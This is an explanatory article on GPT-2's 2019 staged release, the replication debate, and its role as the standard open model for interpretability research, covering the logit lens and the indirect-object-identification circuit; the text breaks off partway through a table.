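# GPT-2 as the standard open model for outside interpretability and alignment research, 2019–2022

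## What GPT-2 is and how OpenAI released it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and published it in four sizes over the next nine months. By November, anyone could download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run or alter the model on their own hardware. Over the following three years, many researchers outside the companies that train the most capable models did so. Some worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Others worked on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend and detecting when they do not. People disagree about how much researchers could learn from such a small model, and part of the disagreement depends on what OpenAI published in 2019 and what it withheld.

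### From text to a predicted word

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, wrote the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each symbol given all the symbols before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to whichever symbol comes next in a large body of text. OpenAI gave the released models no other training, such as training to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

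The symbols are tokens, which are chunks of text, often a whole common word together with the space before it. Radford and colleagues built the list of tokens by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur side by side. They blocked merges between letters and punctuation, because otherwise "dog." and "dog?" would each have taken up a place in the list. The final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, including all 256 bytes, so it can represent any string. The model can process up to 1,024 tokens at once.

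Suppose the input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 first converts each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest version, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position that every later part of the model takes its input from and adds its output to. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it twice:

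x′ = x + (the summed outputs of the layer's attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (the output of the layer's MLP)

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It sets each weight by comparing two short lists of numbers, a "query" computed at the current position and a "key" computed at the position being weighted. The better the two match, the larger the weight. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. In the example, a head at the final "to" might place most of its weight on "Mary", which brings information about that name to the position where the model has to make its prediction. The head can't use information from later tokens, which suits the model to generating text, according to the documentation of Hugging Face, a company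 that hosts AI models for download.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. In the smallest model, it expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

After the last layer, GPT-2 multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

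pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Each part only adds to the stream, so the final value is essentially a sum. In the smallest model, the terms are the starting lists, the outputs of 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and the outputs of 12 MLP layers. Researchers who have the weights can compute any of these terms, and can delete or replace one to see how the prediction changes, which they couldn't do through a website that only lets them type text.

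### Four sizes, one dataset

All four versions share this design but differ in the number of layers and the width of the residual stream. OpenAI initially published parameter counts that were too low and later corrected them, so the models called "117M" and "345M" in older papers are called "124M" and "355M" in newer ones. The accuracy column below shows Radford and colleagues' results on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context.

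| Size | Count in the 2019 paper | Layers | Width | LAMBADA accuracy | Weights public from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 12 | 768 | 46.0% | 14 February 2019 |
| 355M | 345M | 24 | 1,024 | 55.5% | May 2019 |
| 774M | 762M | 36 | 1,280 | 60.1% | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5B (1,558M) | 1,542M | 48 | 1,600 | 63.2% | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI trained all the GPT-2 models on WebText, a dataset it built for the purpose. Radford and colleagues gathered the pages behind 45 million links posted on the forum Reddit that had earned at least three "karma" points, which they took as a rough sign that someone had found the page worth reading. They used links from before 2018, removed duplicates, and dropped Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. That left about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Even the largest model underfitted this data, meaning it had not yet learned all it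 could from it.

### Nine months of staged release

AI researchers normally publish a paper's software along with the paper. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes this as a standing expectation, and that expectation explains much of the controversy around GPT-2. OpenAI broke with the custom on 14 February 2019. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, described the 1.5B model and its results, but the company released only the 124M version, the paper and some code for generating text. OpenAI said it was worried that people would misuse the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam or phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

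In May OpenAI released the 355M model and named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing successively larger versions with time in between to study the effects of each. It also began to share the two largest models privately with partners in AI and security. OpenAI released 355M because it judged that the risk of misuse, though higher than with 124M, was substantially lower than with 1.5B, and because it thought many groups could already train an equally capable model. It also released a large set of text samples from all four sizes, including the two not yet public.

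The 774M model followed on 20 August, by which time OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was measuring how well statistical methods detect GPT-2's text after the model is fine-tuned on a specialised subject.

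The early results gave little support for releasing larger versions. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better samples, as a disinformation team would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's ability. Detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need 99.9% or more. OpenAI said the credibility studies made it more cautious in general, but it still released the intermediate size and planned to release the largest in a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse gave it reason to stop.

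On 5 November OpenAI published the 1.5B weights. The Cornell group had by then asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger models out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for 355M, 6.72 for 774M and 6.91 for 1.5B. Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI cited the small second gain as a reason for going ahead. That reasoning is sound for the risk that readers will believe the model's text. It is less relevant to the risk that people will train the model further for their own ends. The Middlebury researchers had shown this was possible by producing versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions.

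OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the 1.5B model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for use without other evidence. For example, if one document in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, about five out of every six documents it flagged would be human-written.

OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the cautious release worked. The partner studies were not fully independent, since OpenAI decided who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, later proposed that a neutral board make that choice, partly because auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

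OpenAI said the November release was meant to help people detect GPT-2's outputs. Anyone with the weights can generate unlimited examples for training a detector, and OpenAI had found that training on a larger model's text makes detectors more accurate. The company also wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release, even though others had published larger language models since August. OpenAI did not list interpretability among its reasons, and the closest it came was in the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses and limits. As Hugging Face quotes it, OpenAI expected the main users to be researchers who wanted to "better understand the behaviors, capabilities, biases, and constraints" of such models.

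### Replications and the case against withholding

Critics immediately attacked the February decision. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. An open letter compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that society had survived Photoshop because everyone knew photographs could be faked. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of fast.ai, a teaching and research group, presented a case for release but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

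The objection that mattered most in practice was that withholding a model does little if other people can build it. OpenAI had anticipated this in February, when it said it knew some researchers could reproduce the work, but that its strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. So the dispute was over how hard replication was and how many of those who could do it would choose not to.

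Two groups of students supplied evidence on both points. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy described how he had trained a full-size model while an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. He had never worked with transformers, GPT-2's type of network. The project took him around 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, and Google lent him the specialised chips for free. He published his code and two smaller models, one slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M model, and promised to release the 1.5B weights on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He later helped found the open-model group EleutherAI.

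He then changed his mind. In a later post, *Addendum*, he reported that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next. On LAMBADA, his copy scored 109.47 and OpenAI's scored 8.63. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 43.79 and 18.67. Even the smallest model Radford and colleagues reported did better than Leahy's on both, with 35.13 and 29.41. He had matched the model's size and the computing power, but OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess at settings such as the learning rate schedule. He thought the faults would be easy to fix. He still kept the weights private, because someone might use them as a shortcut to a stronger model and because publishing them would have weakened his new position.

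The second attempt, *OpenGPT-2*, succeeded. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues released a 1.5B model in August 2019, after OpenAI's 774M release. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no background in language modelling. The team adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and reported perplexities close to OpenAI's on most datasets. They valued the computing at about $50,000, though Google had again provided it. They justified publishing by arguing that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that they had just shown it was not. They also argued that keeping large language models private hampered defenders, because these models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

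Other groups held back models they could have released. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model, the Grover team held back its largest versions at first, and AI21 Labs released only a 345M variant of its own system. OpenAI saw this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible, and noted that nobody had yet released a full-size model. The Brown students released one later that month.

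On this record, OpenAI could delay the spread of such a model, as it had claimed, but only for about six months, which supports the critics who said it could not keep one scarce for long. The delay depended on several groups choosing not to release their models and on some missing training details. It ended when one team disagreed and released a comparable model, more than two months before OpenAI published its own 1.5B weights. Opinion on staged release stayed divided. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) mentions both the debate over GPT-2 and later recommendations of the method.

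### What outsiders could download

By the end of 2019 the position was as follows.

| Item | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Final weights, all four sizes | Yes |
| Code for running the model and generating text | Yes |
| OpenAI's training code | No |
| Sample outputs | Yes, from all four sizes |
| Detector, with weights | Yes |
| Model card | Yes |
| WebText training documents | No |
| Code that built WebText | No |
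| WebText test documents | Yes, 250,000 |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No |

OpenAI published two sets of GPT-2 samples for each model size, each with 250,000 training examples. For one set, the model sampled each token from its full probability distribution, and for the other, only from the 40 most likely tokens. Simple detectors were more accurate on the second set, scoring in the mid-90s per cent, compared with the mid-70s to high 80s on the first. OpenAI built the stronger detector from November by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's text from WebText. People could download it through OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*. OpenAI admitted that publishing it would also help people who wanted to evade it.

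People could adapt the finished model despite the missing training code. An outside developer known as nshepperd added a training script to a copy of OpenAI's code, according to the notes in a later copy, *gpt-2*. But nobody outside OpenAI could recover the exact settings of the original training run.

OpenAI has not published WebText's training data. In June 2026, Hugging Face's page for the model still included the statement that this data "has not been released as a dataset one can browse". The 250,000 documents that OpenAI did publish come from WebText's test portion. They show what kind of text WebText contained, but GPT-2 was not trained on them.

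Most people have used OpenWebText, a substitute for WebText that Gokaslan and Cohen built from Reddit links. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* puts it at 8,013,769 documents and 40 gigabytes, about the size of the original. In April 2023 it was being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). It only approximates WebText, because OpenAI never disclosed its cleaning rules. Gokaslan and Cohen discarded every document shorter than 128 tokens, while the published WebText samples include documents as short as 40.

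Hugging Face's documentation calls the four finished GPT-2 models "checkpoints", and anyone can download them. In the stricter sense, a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and OpenAI's release announcements and code repositories offer none of those for GPT-2. Outsiders could therefore study the finished models but not how they developed during training, which shaped the questions they could ask. Retraining a small model from scratch has since become cheap. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, described a way to do it on one rented server, and anyone who does so can save as many checkpoints as they like. However, those checkpoints would record a new training run on different data, not OpenAI's 2019 run.

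## How far GPT-2 became the default model outside the labs

BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the default for most academics who studied language models between 2019 and 2022. GPT-2 was the usual choice for a narrower group of researchers who needed downloadable weights and wanted a model that writes text one token at a time, as GPT-3 and its successors do. That group included many of the people concerned with alignment. Counts of published papers support the claim about BERT, but the evidence for the claim about GPT-2 is weaker because those counts leave out the forums where alignment researchers posted much of their work.

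### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the history of both groups. The older group, in natural language processing (NLP), was analysing neural language models by 2016, held a dedicated workshop from 2018, and gained its own track at ACL, the field's main conference, in 2020. Many of its questions came from linguistics, such as whether a model represents parts of speech.

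The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for working out which algorithms a network's weights implement. In 2021, after several of the researchers had moved to the AI company Anthropic, the group turned to language models. Newcomers often came from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many were drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 this community shared most of its work on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some members opposed publishing at all, because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

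The two communities used such similar methods that NLP researchers complained about newcomers rediscovering their results. Methods therefore don't explain much of why they studied different models. Each community probably chose between BERT and GPT-2 based on the kind of system it wanted to understand.

### Filling in blanks and predicting the next word

Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, divide language models into "masked" ones, which fill in blanks, and "autoregressive" ones, which predict what comes next. BERT is masked. During training it sees text with some tokens hidden and learns to guess them from the words on both sides. GPT-2 sees only what comes before. For a single hidden token sᵢ in a text of n tokens, the two models estimate:

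BERT: p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₙ)

GPT-2: p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ___, and she thanked him", BERT can use the later word "she" to predict the missing name. GPT-2 can use only the words before the blank, so it must rely on the earlier names.

BERT uses the context on both sides of a word, which helps when the whole text is already available, such as when labeling a review as positive or answering a question about a passage. It did very well on tests of such tasks. In September 2019, *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* noted that GPT-2 "has not yet climbed leaderboards like BERT has", and that OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions. The staged release thus kept the most capable GPT-2 models from academics just as research on BERT was starting to grow quickly.

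GPT-2's advantage is that it can generate text. Partly for that reason, *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (2022) called it a "true" language model and tested it alongside BERT. The effect of the training method is hard to isolate in that comparison because the GPT-2 model had 1,542 million parameters and the BERT model had 110 million.

For someone worried about future AI systems, whether a model predicted the next word mattered more than its leaderboard scores. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was a much larger next-word model than GPT-2, so a researcher who wanted to know how such a system works had good reason to start with GPT-2. Academic analysts made the move later. According to Chang and Bergen, academic work had concentrated so heavily on BERT that it became known as "BERTology", and it shifted towards large next-word models after 2020.

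### What the counts cover

The most detailed count comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on transformer language models' knowledge of syntax. Counting each model once per paper gave 609 instances of 54 models. BERT accounted for 30% of these instances, or about 180 papers, slightly more than half of those reviewed. BERT and its variants together accounted for 58% of instances, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) accounted for 62%.

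GPT-2, RoBERTa and the multilingual BERT therefore accounted for 32% together. GPT-2's share was below BERT's 30%, and it was at least 11% if the review names the four models in order of frequency. BERT's type of model was also more common than GPT-2's. Of the papers, 59% studied only models that read in both directions, like BERT, 28% studied only next-word models, like GPT-2, and 13% studied both.

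These figures are good evidence about academic research on syntax but weaker evidence about interpretability as a whole, since a researcher looking for stored facts or social bias might well choose a different model. Graichen and colleagues also excluded blog posts and theses. Their database includes *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a paper that traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John. It omits posts such as the one from 2020 in which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the "logit lens", a way of reading off GPT-2's provisional prediction at each layer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later used that method widely.

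A total that runs to 2025 probably understates BERT's lead in 2019–2022, because work on two-way models dominated the early years and next-word models overtook them later. One sign of this shift is that the number of studies probing two-way models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Probing means training a small classifier to detect information in a model's internal values.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released since summer 2019. The typical gap between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. In a similar check of a conference later in 2021, the gap was two years. Ten papers are too few to estimate a share precisely, but the result fits the syntax review and the impression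 of people in the field. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) described BERT as "the most popular choice" for probing and noted that researchers rarely probed newer models.

Larger surveys do not show what share of papers used GPT-2, because they sort papers in other ways. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *From Insights to Actions* that the number of interpretability and analysis papers at two leading NLP conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. Calderon and Reichart (2024) classified about 2,000 interpretability papers by method in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*.

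GPT-2 was still among the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Those downloads include companies and hobbyists as well as researchers, so the ranking shows little about what people used the model for.

### Reasons researchers gave for choosing GPT-2

Researchers seldom explain at length why they picked a model, but Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) did in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. They wanted to interpret a model's weights directly, without running text through it, and they worked mainly with the 355M version of GPT-2. One reason was that they were proposing a general framework, so one concrete example was enough. The reason they considered more important was a detail of GPT-2's last step.

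Apart from a rescaling step, GPT-2 computes its logits as xE, where x is the final residual stream and E is the matrix that also holds the vector for each input token. A researcher can also multiply E by any set of weights v that has the same length as the stream, such as the numbers that one MLP unit adds to it. The product vE gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what that unit promotes. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and applied this method to the changes in its weights, they got words that people use to praise or criticise films.

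BERT has an extra layer with a nonlinear function before this multiplication, so its last step has the form g(x)E and the shortcut is no longer justified. This may matter little in practice, since Dar and colleagues also used their method to match up the layers of two BERT models trained from different random starting points, and it worked well. GPT-2 fit the theory better, but it was not the only model they could have used.

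Other choices suggest that researchers often preferred a small model even when a larger one was available. *Interpretability in the Wild* set out to explain "a crisp task in a particular model" and used the 124M version, three years after OpenAI had published the 1.5B weights. The 124M version has 144 attention heads, few enough for a team to test each one separately, while the 1.5B model has 1,200.

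More generally, Bowman suggests that analysts use older models because they want to be sure they can reproduce effects others have already observed. A community therefore tends to stay with the model it adopted first. This kept academics with BERT and could equally keep mechanistic interpretability researchers with GPT-2.

### Software for loading a model and looking inside it

Most outsiders obtained GPT-2 through Transformers, a free software library from Hugging Face. Users can download and load a model with two lines of code (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019, *Transformers*). The library keeps the code for most models in a single file each and stays close to the original implementation, so that users can "easily dissect the inner workings". It also uses the same commands across models where possible, so a script written for one often needs few changes to run another.

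The library made both GPT-2 and BERT easy to use, and both were popular downloads between October 2019 and May 2020. This helps explain why researchers preferred either of them to models that came without convenient code, but not why anyone preferred GPT-2 to BERT.

The Transformers library was less helpful for changing what happened inside a model while it was running. Neel Nanda ran into this problem when he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. Anthropic had an in-house tool for this called Garcon, and he found little like it publicly available. In 2022 he published his own library, EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens. In his introduction to it, he described it as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models".

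It lets the user save any internal value as the model processes a text, including the residual stream after each layer, the weights each attention head assigns to earlier positions, and the output of each head or MLP layer. The user can also attach a short function to any of those points to edit, remove or replace the value there, and the model carries on with the altered version.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular head helps GPT-2 choose "Mary" in the example from the previous section. The steps are:

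1. Run the original sentence and save the head's output.
2. Run a version with the two names exchanged, where the correct answer is "John".
3. During that second run, replace the head's output with the saved one.
4. Compare the logits for "Mary" and "John" with and without the replacement.

If the swap makes "Mary" more likely relative to "John", the head carries information that affects the choice of name. This technique is called activation patching. Researchers can use the same tool for ablation, replacing the head's output with zeros or its average value to see what the model can no longer do.

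Nanda argued that newcomers could solve important open problems with a small model in a Colab notebook, a web page that runs code on Google's computers. This made GPT-2 a natural first model for people without a laboratory. But TransformerLens arrived too late to explain choices made between 2019 and 2021. Over time, it also made it easier to switch from GPT-2 to other models. For example, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits across six models and thanked the TransformerLens developers.

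### What else was available, year by year

The table lists the main next-word models of each year. The middle column covers those whose weights anyone could download.

| Year | Open-weight next-word models | Larger models without public weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (up to 1.5B), OpenGPT-2 (1.5B), Salesforce's CTRL (1.6B) | Nvidia's Megatron-LM (8.3B) |
| 2020 | GPT-2 still the usual choice | OpenAI's GPT-3 (175B) |
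| 2021 | GPT-Neo (up to 2.7B), GPT-J (6B) | DeepMind's Gopher (280B) |
| 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta's OPT (up to 66B), BigScience's BLOOM (176B) | Google's PaLM (540B) |

In 2019, Google also published the weights of T5, which had up to 11 billion parameters. T5 processes its whole input in both directions before generating any text, so it was not a direct substitute for GPT-2.

For a little over a year after November 2019, GPT-2 was among the largest language models that outside researchers could conveniently run. That ended in March 2021, when EleutherAI released the larger GPT-Neo, followed in June by GPT-J, which was larger still. From then on, anyone with enough computer memory could choose a bigger model, so researchers used GPT-2 because they preferred it or because their hardware limited them.

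Many researchers kept using GPT-2. The *‘GPT-2’ directory*, a dated bibliography on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists 14 items from 2021 and 23 from 2022. It is a loose personal collection that includes a question about file compression, and few of its entries concern interpretability. Still, it gives no sign that interest collapsed once larger models were available.

Earlier results gave researchers another reason to keep using GPT-2. In October 2026, *What Survives Distillation?* compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a compressed copy with six layers instead of twelve. It could draw on two circuits that others had already mapped in GPT-2, one for the Mary and John sentence and one for comparing years. With an unstudied model, the researchers would have had to find the circuits before studying how compression affected them.

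The harm done by sticking with older models depends on what a study is for. Bowman warned that results from old models give a false picture of what current ones can do. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have analysed with nearly the same code, reached 96%. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* defended work on older models by arguing that its main contribution is the method, which others can adapt as long as newer models keep a similar layered structure. That defence is reasonable for a technique such as activation patching, but much weaker for a claim that language models in general lack some ability, if the only evidence comes from a model released in 2018 or 2019.

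## The view that a small open model was enough to learn from

By the end of 2022, anyone with enough hardware could download a language model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Some researchers still thought GPT-2 was a good model to learn from, even in its smallest version. Among them were Neel Nanda, who had recently published the library that became TransformerLens, and the team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*. Both hoped to understand much larger models eventually. They argued that researchers could explain very little of what a real language model does, and that studying a small one was the quickest way to learn how to explain more.

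### The case for a small model

GPT-2 small was the larger option for the Redwood team. Earlier work in mechanistic interpretability had mostly explained simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in broad terms. Many of the small models were toy transformers, which researchers train only to study. Nanda, for example, published twelve with one to four layers. Researchers can explain a toy model more completely because it has less room for complicated machinery, but it may lack whatever makes real models hard to understand.

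GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and OpenAI trained it to predict all kinds of web text, so the parts that handle one task sit among parts that handle thousands of others. Nanda described the step after toy models as taking a real model like this one, "not designed to be tractable to interpret", and working out how it does one thing. The Redwood team expected a less complete explanation than a toy model would allow, but more confidence that the lessons would apply to larger systems. They especially wanted evidence that mechanistic interpretability of large models "wasn't doomed".

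Small models also made experiments fast and cheap. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a notebook that repeats part of Redwood's analysis. In it, Nanda praised the field's "extremely short feedback loops" and said he had designed the library to keep the gap between an idea and its result as small as possible. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* also uses GPT-2 small, and readers need only a free Colab account to follow it.

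Memory was the main obstacle to doing the same with larger models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 0.25 gigabytes for GPT-2 small, 12 for GPT-J and 40 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Most graphics cards at the time had 16 gigabytes or less. By Nanda's rule of thumb, a free Colab notebook could run the 1.5B GPT-2, a decent card could run GPT-J at reduced precision, and GPT-NeoX and larger models needed several cards or a very expensive one. He advised newcomers to start by explaining the smallest model that could do a task, since this would make the larger ones easier to analyse later.

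Nanda also wanted a set of solved cases for checking new methods. Many interpretability methods are easy to apply to large models but reveal little about how the models work, and their output is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. If researchers already know how a model does a task, they can see what a new method finds and what it misses. Around the start of 2023, Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20.

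Researchers have since used GPT-2's circuits in this way. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. These are add-on networks that represent a model's computation as a small number of readable features. Goodfire tested them on comparing years because others had already mapped the circuit for that task and because the circuit depends heavily on MLP layers, which transcoders are meant to explain.

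The Redwood team compared GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology. Biologists study a few species, such as the fruit fly, in great detail and expect much of what they learn to apply to other species. The comparison assumes that language models are similar enough for findings about one to apply to others, which researchers have to test.

### The logit lens

One person developed the logit lens by exploring a downloaded model. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist used it to look at what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped partway through its layers, and published a Colab notebook so that readers could try it.

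Let xₖ be the residual stream at one position after layer k. Later layers only add to the stream, so GPT-2's final logits are:

final logits = LN(xₖ + everything the later layers add) E

As before, E is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. LN is the final layer norm, the rescaling step just before it, which subtracts the average of the stream's numbers, divides by their spread and applies a learned adjustment. The logit lens replaces the later layers' contribution with zero:

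logit lens at layer k = LN(xₖ) E

The usual formula then turns these scores into probabilities. The method needs no training and only one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed a question about the capital of Poland through the 24 layers of the 355M model. Their prompts for this task first gave an example, such as France and Paris. At the position where GPT-2 has to answer, the lens gave these readings:

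| Point in the model | Top word |
|---|---|
| First several layers | Neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" |
| Layer 18 | "Poland" |
| Layer 19, after attention but before the MLP | "Poland" |
| Layer 19, after the MLP | "Warsaw" |
| Remaining layers | "Warsaw" |

GPT-2 appears to retrieve the country first and then convert it into the capital in the layer 19 MLP. If so, that MLP's output should also work on other countries. Merullo and colleagues saved the output and gave GPT-2 a nonsense text that repeated the words "table mug free China". When they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved one, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

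Across all the countries, the same substitution moved the correct capital from about tenth place to about third. It put the capital first in only 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% it had no real effect. So the part identified with the lens does help turn countries into capitals, but it doesn't fully account for the conversion.

The examples in *interpreting GPT* came from running the 1.5B model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In general, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, the middle layers gave a fairly good guess, and the later layers refined it. After "an aut", the guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma and never became the correct "billion". A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT had described much the same technique a few months earlier, but mechanistic interpretability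 researchers took up the GPT-2 version.

The lens would fail on a network that performed exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated the stream at every layer, because multiplying its middle layers by E would produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate the stream this way. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information tends to stay in the same form. Training also usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

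nostalgebraist called the method a lens because it reveals only part of what the stream contains. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens didn't show that word as the prediction until the very last layers. GPT-2 must have kept some record of the word in the meantime, in a form that the lens mostly missed.

The formula has a more basic weakness, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, traced to the zero. If the later layers usually add something far from zero, leaving it out distorts the reading. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In GPT-Neo, it gave some words too much probability at nearly every layer. Belrose and colleagues' replacement, the tuned lens, adjusts the stream before decoding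 it:

tuned lens at layer k = LN(Aₖxₖ + bₖ) E

They trained the matrix Aₖ and the constant bₖ separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to the stream at one point would alter the stream at the end of the model.

*MicroLens* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Google's Gemma-3-4B, using a prompt that asks indirectly for the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the word "Dallas", the Jacobian lens placed "Texas" among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at that position made the model answer "Sacramento", so the information was already affecting the answer there. Information may therefore be present at a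 layer even when the logit lens doesn't find it.

The logit lens is good evidence for part of Nanda's argument. It came from an experiment on GPT-2 that took little compute, and researchers were still refining it six years later. But they found its most serious faults by trying it on other models, and they would have been too confident in it if they had used only GPT-2.

### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

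The Redwood team wanted to explain a behaviour from input to output. They chose indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random and varying the order of the names.

Their measure was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It has a simple meaning, because when one probability is divided by the other, everything except the two logits cancels:

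p(Mary) / p(John) = exp(z_Mary − z_John)

In one example from TransformerLens, GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference is 2.74, and exp(2.74) is about 15, so the model gave "Mary" about 15 times the probability of "John" (70.1% and 4.5%). Most of the remaining probability went to words such as "the" and "them". The logit difference is useful because it ignores these words, separating the choice between the names from whether a name comes next at all.

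Across 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability for the right name was 49%, because other words could also follow.

According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model carries out roughly this procedure:

1. Find all the names that have appeared in the sentence.
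2. Remove any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The team attributed most of the computation to 26 of the 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
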